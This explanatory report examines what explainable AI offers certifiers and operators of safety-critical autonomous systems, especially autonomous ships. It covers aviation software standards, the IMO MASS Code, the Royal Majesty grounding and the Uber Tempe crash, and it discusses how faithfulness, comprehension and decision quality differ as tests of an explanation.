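# Explainable AI for safety-critical autonomous systems: what certifiers and operators need, and what explanations deliver

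## What an explanation has to do for a certifier and for an operator

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to give people usable reasons for what AI systems do. It is needed mainly because of machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until a program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting model may detect ships in a camera image very reliably, but nobody can tell from its numbers why it produced one output rather than another.

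This hardly matters in a film recommender, but in a safety-critical system, whose failure can kill people or cause serious damage, it troubles two groups in particular. A certifier is the authority or classification society that decides whether a system may enter service, and it wants evidence that the system is safe before anyone depends on it. An operator, such as a navigator or pilot, supervises or uses the system in service and wants to know when to step in. Developers now offer both groups explanations for cars, aircraft and autonomous ships. Regulators call ships that can run to some degree without human control maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS).

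### How conventional software earns approval

Aviation has one of the most exacting written procedures. Developers of airborne software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one way, though not the only one, to show that software meets its rules. The standard consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence a developer must produce.

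How much evidence a certifier needs depends on the harm a failure could do. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that safety engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade each by severity, which determines the software's level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Their test system uses neural networks to identify which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. It supports cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A.

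At the upper levels, much of the work goes into traceability. Suppose a ship's warning system must sound an alarm when another vessel will pass within one nautical mile. A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare the predicted distance with that limit. A tester runs the code with distances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 nautical miles and files the results. An auditor can then trace the requirement to the code, the tests and the results. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists these links for DO-178C.

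The auditor can also trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, which exposes code that has no requirement. Such code is called "extraneous", and Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that it counts against the applicant even when it works correctly. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, because a line that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. The whole trace amounts to an explanation, though engineers seldom call it one. For any behaviour of the program, someone can point to the lines that cause it and the requirement that justifies them.

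Ships have a looser version of this. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and survey them, and their international association, IACS, publishes common requirements for shipboard software. IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023) sorts systems by what a failure could lead to: no danger (category I, such as entertainment), eventual danger (category II), or immediate danger (category III, such as steering control). For categories II and III, the society approves a description of the system and surveys tests of it. The document's terminology includes black-box testing, in which a tester changes the inputs and watches the outputs without knowing the inner workings. The requirements don't apply to navigation systems regulated by SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, which excludes much of the equipment closest to collision avoidance.

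### What training does to the trace

Suppose the warning system must now find vessels in camera images. The requirement can be as plain as before: detect any vessel longer than ten metres within two miles by day. But no programmer writes the code that recognises a vessel. A training algorithm sets perhaps millions of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them only does simple arithmetic. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge it practically impossible to map the weights to specific functions, so the model cannot in practice meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) links the loss of transparency to this missing traceability, because without it a person can no longer follow how the input leads to the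 output.

The failure of coverage is harder to notice, because a developer can still meet the objective, even though doing so provides almost no evidence. Conventional code has branches, and each one needs a test that enters it. A neural network has hardly any branches, and every input runs through the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

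Aviation regulators are responding with learning assurance, which is documented evidence that a model's data, training and testing support its intended function. The certifier asks where the images came from, whether they cover the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is specified to work), and how the model performs on images not used in training. An early trial involved a small network that recommends cruising levels to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues' list of what Collins submitted does not include reasons for individual recommendations. So explanations are not the only possible substitute for the missing trace, at least where little is at stake.

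Little was at stake in this case, because the function was level D and the pilot could ignore the advice. Dmitriev and colleagues also show how a network can meet the level D objectives, by treating the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. This approach does not work at level C. The joint international standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324, will at first cover only levels C and D, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. A system that steers a ship through traffic can do far more harm than one that advises a pilot on altitude.

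For such systems, engineers often use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a ferry's collision-avoidance system is acceptably safe on one named crossing, by day, in visibility above two miles. That claim rests on smaller ones: that the detector finds kayaks as well as ships, that the planner follows the rules, and that a person can take over in time. Each of these needs its own support. In aviation, the FAA supports a related framework called the Overarching Properties. Luettig and colleagues describe how an applicant using it breaks each argument down until documents or test results support every remaining premise. When they tried this on their lamp detector, they found several "defeaters", considerations that undermine the argument.

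An explanation can enter a safety case as one of those supports. For example, a developer may claim that the detector responds to hulls and not to wakes, and offer as evidence pictures of the image regions that influenced it. If the pictures misrepresent the network, that part of the argument is unsupported, however convincing they look.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Writers on explainable AI often use "transparency" and related terms as if they meant the same thing. Transparency means making a system's state, inputs, reasoning, plans and limits visible to the people who depend on it. A screen that shows which vessels the system is tracking and what course it intends to steer adds transparency, even if it gives no reasons.

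Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A decision tree with six branches is interpretable because a person can follow it from top to bottom, unlike a network with a million weights.

An explanation is information offered as the reason for a particular output or for the system's general behaviour, and it can be wrong. An explanation method is a procedure that produces explanations from a model. Feature attribution, for instance, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A reader can inspect an interpretable model's computation directly, but an explanation of a network usually comes from a second procedure. Somebody has to check separately the explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the computation behind the output.

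Definitions of "explainability" vary. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, reserve the term for transparency that non-experts can use. Their definition of transparency also requires honesty and excludes false or deceptive information, so an unfaithful explanation adds no transparency.

### Who reads explanations, and what they must decide

*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2021), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a vessel whose camera system detects another ship. The developer needs the probability that the classification is correct, the operator needs the other ship's name, speed, heading and destination, and a passenger may only need to know that the system has noticed it.

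Four kinds of reader matter most for safety, and they differ in what they must decide and how long they have. A developer decides whether to release a model or retrain it, and can take weeks. A certifier decides whether the system may enter service and under what limits. That decision covers every output the system will give in its operational design domain, so a good explanation of one output helps little. An operator has to judge a single output, sometimes with less than a minute to decide whether to take over. An investigator has to establish after an accident what the system detected and why it acted as it did, which requires a record the system kept at the time. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, partly follows this division and distinguishes one kind of explainability for developers and certifiers from another for end users.

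The engineering body IEEE has a standard that grades transparency audience by audience. IEEE 7001-2021 covers users, certifiers, investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the general public, with five levels for each that run, in the words of the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, "from minimally acceptable to stringent". Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the draft, give shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots:

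| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
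| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The certifier's scale instead starts with documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels, the certifier may need the source code, everything required to repeat the tests and, for a learning system, the composition and origin of the training data.

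An assessor using the draft checks only whether a system demonstrably has the property for a given level. This keeps the standard testable, but confirming that a robot has a "why" function is much easier than confirming that its answers are true. The drafters knew this, and some of their discussions were about whether a plain log might be better than an explanation, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors.

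### One crossing, watched from the shore

A simple example with two ships shows what an operator needs from an explanation. Ship A steams north at 12 knots. Ship B is three nautical miles east and four nautical miles north of A, steaming west at 9 knots.

The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, govern this situation. When two power-driven vessels cross and risk colliding, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Here A is the give-way vessel and must act early and substantially. B is the stand-on vessel and must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre if A is plainly failing to act, and it must do so once A's action alone can no longer prevent a collision.

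Whether there is a risk depends on two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach it. If r is B's position relative to A and v is B's velocity relative to A, then

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  CPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

In the example r is (3, 4) miles and v is (−9, −12) knots, so B approaches at 15 knots straight along the line between the ships. TCPA is 20 minutes and CPA is zero. A navigator without a computer would recognize the collision course because B's compass bearing stays constant while the distance shrinks.

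If A turns 30 degrees to starboard immediately, it passes behind B at a distance of about 1.6 miles. If A makes the same turn ten minutes later, the distance is 0.8 miles. Each minute that someone spends working out what the system is doing reduces that distance.

If ship A had no crew aboard, people would look after it from a remote operations centre, usually ashore. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote control, in which the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. They find that unsafe human actions concentrate in handovers and emergencies, when a supervisor has to become a controller.

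By then the operator must have situation awareness, which human-factors researchers divide into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, for example that ship B is five miles off on the starboard bow. Level 2 is understanding what it means. B's bearing is steady, so there is a risk of collision and A must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, which here is a collision in 20 minutes, or a pass at 1.6 miles if A turns now. On an autonomous ship, the operator needs the same three levels of awareness about the system as well. They must know whether it has detected B, whether it treats A as the give-way vessel, and when it will turn. An operator can understand the traffic perfectly and still not know when the system will turn.

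An operator can trust an automated system too much or too little. Winfield and colleagues describe automation bias as a tendency to put unwarranted trust in the accuracy of automated systems. An operator with this bias assumes that nothing is wrong when the screen shows no alert, and so lets a missed detection continue. An operator with too little trust overrides the system when it is right. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

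Calibrated reliance is different from trust. If a system handles 95 of 100 crossings correctly, an operator who accepts every decision is right 95 times and catches none of the five errors. An explanation that makes a hesitant operator accept everything has raised trust, and may have raised the number of correct outcomes, but the five dangerous crossings still go through. To work as a safeguard, it has to help the operator identify those five. However, the Norwegian paper *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* cites experiments in which making a model more transparent could leave users less able to notice its mistakes.

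### Three questions for any explanation

An explanation should be faithful, its reader should understand it, and it should improve what the reader then does. Each of these requires a separate test. To test faithfulness, a researcher can change the input that the explanation identifies and see whether the output changes. To test comprehension, the researcher checks what people can correctly say or predict about the system after seeing the explanation, rather than whether they feel informed. To test whether the explanation improves decisions, the researcher compares people who have it with people who do not, and must include cases in which the system is wrong. A good result on one test does not carry over to the others, as three invented incidents aboard ship A show.

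In the first, A turns to starboard and the screen ashore reads "Giving way to vessel on starboard side". The operator understands the message at once, checks it against the radar and lets the turn go ahead. Without the message, she would have hesitated and interrupted the turn. But the network never applied the crossing rule. It turns right for any large echo ahead, and a separate program looks up whichever rule fits the manoeuvre and prints it. The explanation was false, even though the operator understood it and made a better decision because of it. She comes to no harm that day, but a certifier who took a thousand such messages as proof that the network follows the COLREGs would be badly misled.

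In the second case, the screen shows forty accurate input weights. The operator cannot say what they mean, and when asked what the ship will do next, he guesses wrong. But he has noticed that the panel fills with red shortly before the system gets into difficulty, so he takes over whenever that happens, and he is usually right to. The explanation is faithful and his decisions improve, but he does not understand it and is using the panel only as an alarm. If a software update changes the colours, he will not know that he has lost his cue.

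The third screen reads "No vessel detected within six miles. Holding course." This is why the system is holding course, and the operator could repeat it word for word and correctly predict that the ship will not turn. But the detector has missed a small wooden fishing boat ahead, which is visible on the camera feed. Without the message, the operator would have kept checking the camera, but this true and clear explanation reassures her and she looks away.

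## Two accidents in which the operator did not know what the system knew

The operator in the last of those invented incidents stopped checking because a screen reassured her. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made much the same mistake before it ran aground in 1995, and they had more than a day to notice it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in detail both that grounding and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The ship's equipment involved no machine learning, but its officers, like the person in the test car, had to supervise a machine that nearly always worked.

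### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. If the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, using the compass and speed log. This estimate did not account for sideways drift from wind or current. The officers also had Loran-C, an independent positioning system that used radio stations on land.

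The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which separated from its connector within about an hour of departure.

| Time | What the equipment registered or displayed | What people on the bridge did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:30 | GPS and Loran-C agree to within about a mile | The navigator is satisfied that everything works |
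| 12:52 to 13:12 | The receiver loses the satellites, recovers them briefly and loses them for good. It chirps for one second and displays "SOL" and "DR" | None of the officers notices |
| 10 June, 18:45 to 19:20 | Radar shows a target where the map places the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer assumes it is that buoy. It is probably another one, about 17 miles west of the lanes |
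| From about 20:30 | The map shows the ship between the first and second buoys | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights. The second officer does nothing |
| 21:45 to 22:10 | The map still shows the ship on its track | The second officer tells the master he has seen the second buoy, which is untrue |
| Shortly after 22:10 | No alarm | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. The second officer again does nothing |
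| 22:25 | The ship grounds 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles off its track | The master has the GPS checked against Loran-C and learns that it is at least 15 miles out |

Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver had marked every estimated position it sent to the autopilot as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that marker, because its engineers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the central console looked normal. "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) appeared only on the receiver's own small screen, in the chart room behind the console. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

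As a safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log. Any drift made both positions wrong by the same distance, so the difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

Here d reached 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a knot. If the autopilot had instead compared GPS with Loran-C, and allowed two miles for Loran-C's errors near Bermuda, a steady drift at that rate would have set off the alarm after about four hours. The NTSB concluded that comparing independent receivers, with an alarm, might have prevented the accident.

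The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. They had often seen them during short GPS disruptions, but the autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded then too, and they had come to rely on it. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice that afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. That figure seems inconsistent with the size of the error, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

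Besides poor design, the NTSB found failures in training and operation. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, and the cruise line had not bought the classroom and simulator training that STN Atlas offered. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero instead of the usual three metres, which may have deprived the crew of 40 minutes of warning. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". Its finding of probable cause cites the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him.

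The NTSB's recommendations were similarly broad. It wanted bridge systems to compare positions from independent receivers and announce invalid data, and alarms to continue until someone silenced them. It also called for formal training and better watchkeeping, for engineers to analyse how each component could fail and what would follow, and for an independent authority to inspect and certify the finished bridge.

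### The test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its automated driving software in a modified Volvo, which was driving itself at about 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The following sequence comes from data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distance at 1.2 seconds is an estimate from the recorded speeds.

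| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman and predicted her path | Alerts and the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (107 m) | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No alert. The operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No alert |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No alert |
| 3.9 (74 m) | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No alert |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No alert |
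| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | No alert |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path. The software plans to steer around it | No alert |
| 1.2 (about 22 m) | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. The software suppresses braking for one second | No alert. The operator looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, still in the car's path. The software plans a gradual slowdown | An alert sounds |
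| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's label, so someone walking steadily across the road kept reappearing as a new object with no history. Without that history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object was stationary. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for jaywalkers.

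The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software paused to check the hazard or let the operator take over. The software gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

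A tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. When police recreated the scene, an officer driving slowly could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres before the impact point. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

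The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also held Uber responsible for the conditions in which she worked. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. It had no safety division, and it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's system and its own interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The agency's other contributing factors were the crossing by the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

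The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require safety self-assessments from anyone testing self-driving cars on public roads, and that the regulator evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to vet companies' applications to test, including their plans for dealing with inattentive operators. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

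### Would a reason have helped?

Most of what the two operators lacked was basic information about the system's state: the mode it was in, the inputs it still had and how certain it was about what it had detected. The two accidents allow a rough test of the claim that operators need this information more than they need an explanation of why a system turned or decided not to brake.

The Royal Majesty accident supports the claim. If an officer had been able to ask why the autopilot was steering 336 degrees, an accurate answer would have been that this heading kept the ship on its programmed track, given its current position. He would have understood that and felt even surer that all was well. Asking for the source of the position wouldn't have helped either, because the autopilot had it labelled as GPS. He would have learned what was wrong from the message "No satellites since 13:12, position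 estimated". The NTSB judged that a lasting alarm from the receiver would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible, since this crew was used to responding to the autopilot's alarm.

Still, the receiver's screen already showed the state information, and the officers did not take it in during a day and a half of reading coordinates off it. Making a state visible somewhere on the bridge is therefore a very weak standard. The system has to present the message where people work and require a response when a change is dangerous.

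Tempe is a harder case because the obvious missing message, that the software was suppressing braking, would have come too late for a person to use. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. Police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², so from 43 mph it needed about 21 metres. It had about 22. The software could have stopped the car by braking immediately, but a human could not have reacted in time.

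A low-confidence warning could have come earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had already changed its classification twice, and the car was 74 metres away. The car needed 22 metres to stop, so the operator would have had 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to look up, understand and brake. That might have been enough. But if classifications often change in ordinary traffic, the warning would have sounded so often that operators would have learned to ignore it, as the ship's officers may have learned to ignore "SOL" and "DR".

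Showing the operator a reason would probably have done worse. At 2.5 seconds before impact, a faithful explanation for not braking would have been "bicycle keeping to the next lane". That would have reassured her if she had glanced from her phone to the tablet. She could have seen that it was wrong if she had been watching the road, but then she would also have seen the woman.

Before the trip, people needed to know that the system could not handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This is a limit of the system, rather than a change of state or a reason for one decision. Uber's operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, so the company had good reason to deal with this limit before sending out a car with one person in it.

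The reasons for the system's behavior did help engineers after the crash. The recorded data showed that reclassification was erasing the woman's track, and Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for jaywalking. In the company's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### A remote crew and a misleading picture

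The supervisors in both accidents could look out of a window, but an operator ashore sees only what the ship transmits. The closest evidence for that situation comes from uncrewed aircraft. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Southampton, analysed the loss of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance aircraft, at West Wales Airport in June 2018. They worked from the official accident report with the help of four specialists.

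The aircraft was landing itself in a crosswind. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not register ground contact, so the system aborted the landing and the aircraft began to climb for another attempt. An alert appeared on the pilots' status display, but the crew were looking at the video feed. They saw the aircraft drift onto the grass and believed it had landed there. Four seconds after the automatic abort, a pilot ordered an abort manually and got no response. Two seconds later he cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree.

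Psychologists call this a mode error because the pilot took an action that suited the mode he thought the aircraft was in. Being told the aircraft was "climbing" would have been enough to stop him. In this case the reason, "no ground contact detected", might also have helped, because it contradicted what the crew believed. But the alert was hard to see, while the video was vivid, even though it came from a camera that now faced backwards and was never meant to guide landings.

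Lynch and colleagues suggest more prominent alerts with sound, practice in handling emergencies, and perhaps switching the video off during landing. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from a single accident and the team did not test them. The one about video applies most directly to remotely operated ships, whose designs also rely on cameras. The team cites earlier work on a control station for such ships, in which sound and visual feedback improved performance but a rear camera view could distract operators.

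The timing carries over less well, because ships move more slowly than aircraft and a remote navigator will usually have more than six seconds. But a ship responds slowly to its controls, so the navigator has to decide earlier. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research on people working with automated systems, warns that someone monitoring a trouble-free ship in open water may get bored and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. The Royal Majesty's officers had a long, quiet passage like this, and most of the evidence against their map came from lookouts, whom an uncrewed ship would not have.

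## The international code for autonomous ships and the problem of approving them

A shipowner who wants to sail without lookouts has to convince a government that the ship will be as safe as one with them. The older conventions assume a crew on board and do not fully cover such a ship. Owners have therefore relied on what the shipping news site gCaptain calls "experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements". The flag state is the country where a ship is registered.

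In May 2026, the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* as resolution MSC.595(111). The code provides a common framework, which is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships under the SOLAS convention, and the remote operations centres that control them, wherever the flag state judges the older rules impracticable or insufficient.

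According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version of the Code should follow by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations found these dates unrealistic and wanted the binding version to start in 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it as the target. In the meantime, the U.S. Coast Guard expects governments to submit data on how the Code works in practice, so that IMO can see where the Code needs changing. The working group ran out of time to plan this "experience-building phase" in May, and the committee deferred the planning to its December 2026 session.

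### How a goal-based code works

A prescriptive rule specifies a solution or a number. For example, a rule might require an alarm to sound when another vessel will pass within one nautical mile, which a tester can check in an afternoon. A goal-based rule states what a design must achieve and leaves the method to the designer.

Each chapter in Part III of the Code opens with a goal and breaks it into functional requirements. For many of these, the Code lists expected performances, which are what a ship must do to meet the requirement. The goal of the navigation chapter, for example, is safe navigation, and one of its functional requirements is that the navigation system can act under the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings. The expected performances for this requirement are that decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits, and that any avoiding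 action is based on an assessment of the risk and does not create another intolerable risk.

"Timely" is hard to test because the Code contains hardly any figures. When ship A met ship B in the earlier example, an immediate turn gave a passing distance of 1.6 miles and a turn ten minutes later gave 0.8. The Code does not settle which of these is timely. One of its few figures is that ships should keep their logs for at least 30 days. Its example of how an owner might describe a traffic limit leaves the number of ships open: "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles".

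The flag state's government approves the ship. The ship needs a safety certificate, and a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each autonomous ship it operates. The government can let an organization it recognizes, typically a classification society, issue these certificates.

### What must be visible, and to whom

The Code seldom prescribes a particular test, so the evidence in the table below combines the Code's general rules on surveys and testing with what an owner would most naturally offer.

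| Subject | What must be visible or understandable | To whom | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The system's outputs, with enough information to verify its decisions and take over | Crew and remote operators | Trials with remote operators in realistic situations; a summary of who does which task |
| Remote operation | The state of the connection, which systems the operator can control, and any departure from the ship's operating limits | Remote operators | Survey and tests of the centre together with the ship |
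| Alerts | That something is wrong, how urgent it is, what could follow and, on request, the cause | The operator in charge of the task, and always the master | Simulated faults |
| Handover | Where control currently lies | People in the centre and on board | Trial transfers, including some during a failure |
| Navigation | The information the system has gathered and its analysis, "as necessary" | Not specified | Simulation and full-scale trials against each expected performance |
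| Software | The technology, its development and its methods of operation | "Relevant personnel" | Documents that an auditor can check |
| Risk assessment | The hazards and the measures against them | The flag state | A written assessment by qualified people, and tests of the measures |
| Data recording | A complete record of operations, including automated decision-making | The flag state and accident investigators | Inspection of the logs |

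The provisions on the system's state are the strongest, and they would have addressed much of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty. The Code's examples of necessary alerts include a loss of redundancy and a critical system about to leave its operational design domain. A sound should direct the operator to the display that shows the cause. The one-second chirp in the Royal Majesty's chart room would almost certainly not have met this requirement. The risk assessment should also consider events that affect several systems at once, as the loss of GPS did in that accident.

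The rules on handover are clear about who is in control. Two locations must never control the ship at the same time, and both the centre and the ship must show which one has control. The means of override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. The Code is much vaguer about the person taking over, who should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness. It gives no minimum time, although operators should always be prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which is difficult after six hours of watching an uneventful crossing.

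The final text is less specific about data recording than an earlier draft. The draft called for ships to automatically store the time of every degraded state and every fallback response (what the ship does when it can no longer stay within its limits). Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), proposed deleting this because they thought other provisions covered it. The adopted Code calls for enough detail to restore a complete record. Investigators would probably still get the same data from a careful owner, but the adopted wording gives a careless one more room to argue about what "complete" means.

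### Whether the Code requires explanations

Only one paragraph, 10.4, deals with explainability. It states that software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", and that this applies to every decision-making process. Read alone, this wording could require a reason for each change of course.

According to the next sentence of the paragraph, the purpose is for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", its development and its methods of operation. It lists auditable methods, data sources and design documents as ways to achieve this. A developer could therefore comply by providing thorough documentation and a training course, even if the system never explained a manoeuvre. The more natural reading is that IMO wants people to understand the software in general and does not require an explanation of each AI decision. But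 a flag state could also cite the text to demand one. The Code's 44 defined terms do not include "explainable" or "transparent". The Code also does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning, although IMO announced it as a code for "AI-enabled" ships.

Other paragraphs of the code come closer to what an operator needs. Crew and remote operators should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", and the software should give them accurate and unambiguous information. The cause of an alert is also a simple explanation. For example, "Visibility 1.8 miles, limit 2.0" tells an operator why the system has requested help, and she can check the visibility against a camera.

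None of these provisions requires a test of the system's explanations. The screen described earlier read "Giving way to vessel on starboard side" when the network had never applied the crossing rule. That message arguably breaks the requirement for accurate information, but the Code gives surveyors no procedure for detecting such an error. It also sets no standard for what operators should be able to predict about the ship, and does not call for a comparison of their decisions with and without the explanation. The trials with remote operators would be an obvious opportunity to test their predictions and make that comparison, but the trials' stated purpose is to establish that the system is usable and operationally sound.

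### What certifiers can draw on

The applicant and the flag state have to agree on the criteria for each ship. The general principle is that the ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. For software, the Code refers them to existing standards, including IACS's common requirements, which leave out much collision-avoidance equipment.

Classification societies are starting with narrow uses. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice president of the American society ABS, writes that the industry's attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. One ABS project, still a concept study, would let the officers of a very large ore carrier leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean. ABS's chief technology officer, Patrick Ryan, places the difficulty "not in any single system, but in the interactions" between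 the navigation system, the ship's design and the conditions while the bridge is empty (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). Restricting the conditions makes approval easier, because the certifier has fewer situations to consider and an officer is still aboard.

The German study *VerifAI*, by Koch, Stach and colleagues, goes further towards an actual test. It sets out an audit procedure drawn up with Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency, whose staff would carry it out. A 2024 article of the same name, by Stach, Koch and colleagues, summarizes the procedure. The researchers had surveyed 18 AI products for ships that were on the market or close to it. All 18 used ordinary colour cameras, for which shipping has no standard data format, so an auditor cannot simply reuse one set of tests for every product.

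The manufacturer first divides its system into components and describes each one's inputs and expected outputs. A detector, for example, takes a camera image and should return a list of vessels with their positions. In a preliminary audit, the agency checks that the system contains AI, that the division into components is adequate, that each component has a complete operational design domain, and that there are performance measures with a threshold for success.

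The main audit begins with a check against existing regulations. The auditors then collect their own test data, which must not include anything the manufacturer used in training. They can record real scenes, alter existing recordings or generate artificial ones. The full study includes images generated from prompts such as "fleet of ships on the horizon during a storm". The auditors run the data through each component and compare the results with the thresholds. Finally, they decide what would trigger a new audit, such as a software update or a change in the operating environment. They can limit the new audit to the components that changed.

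The agency would establish whether the system works without needing to know how. The procedure can therefore be used for any kind of model, and a certifier can do without explanations, as the FAA did with Collins's network.

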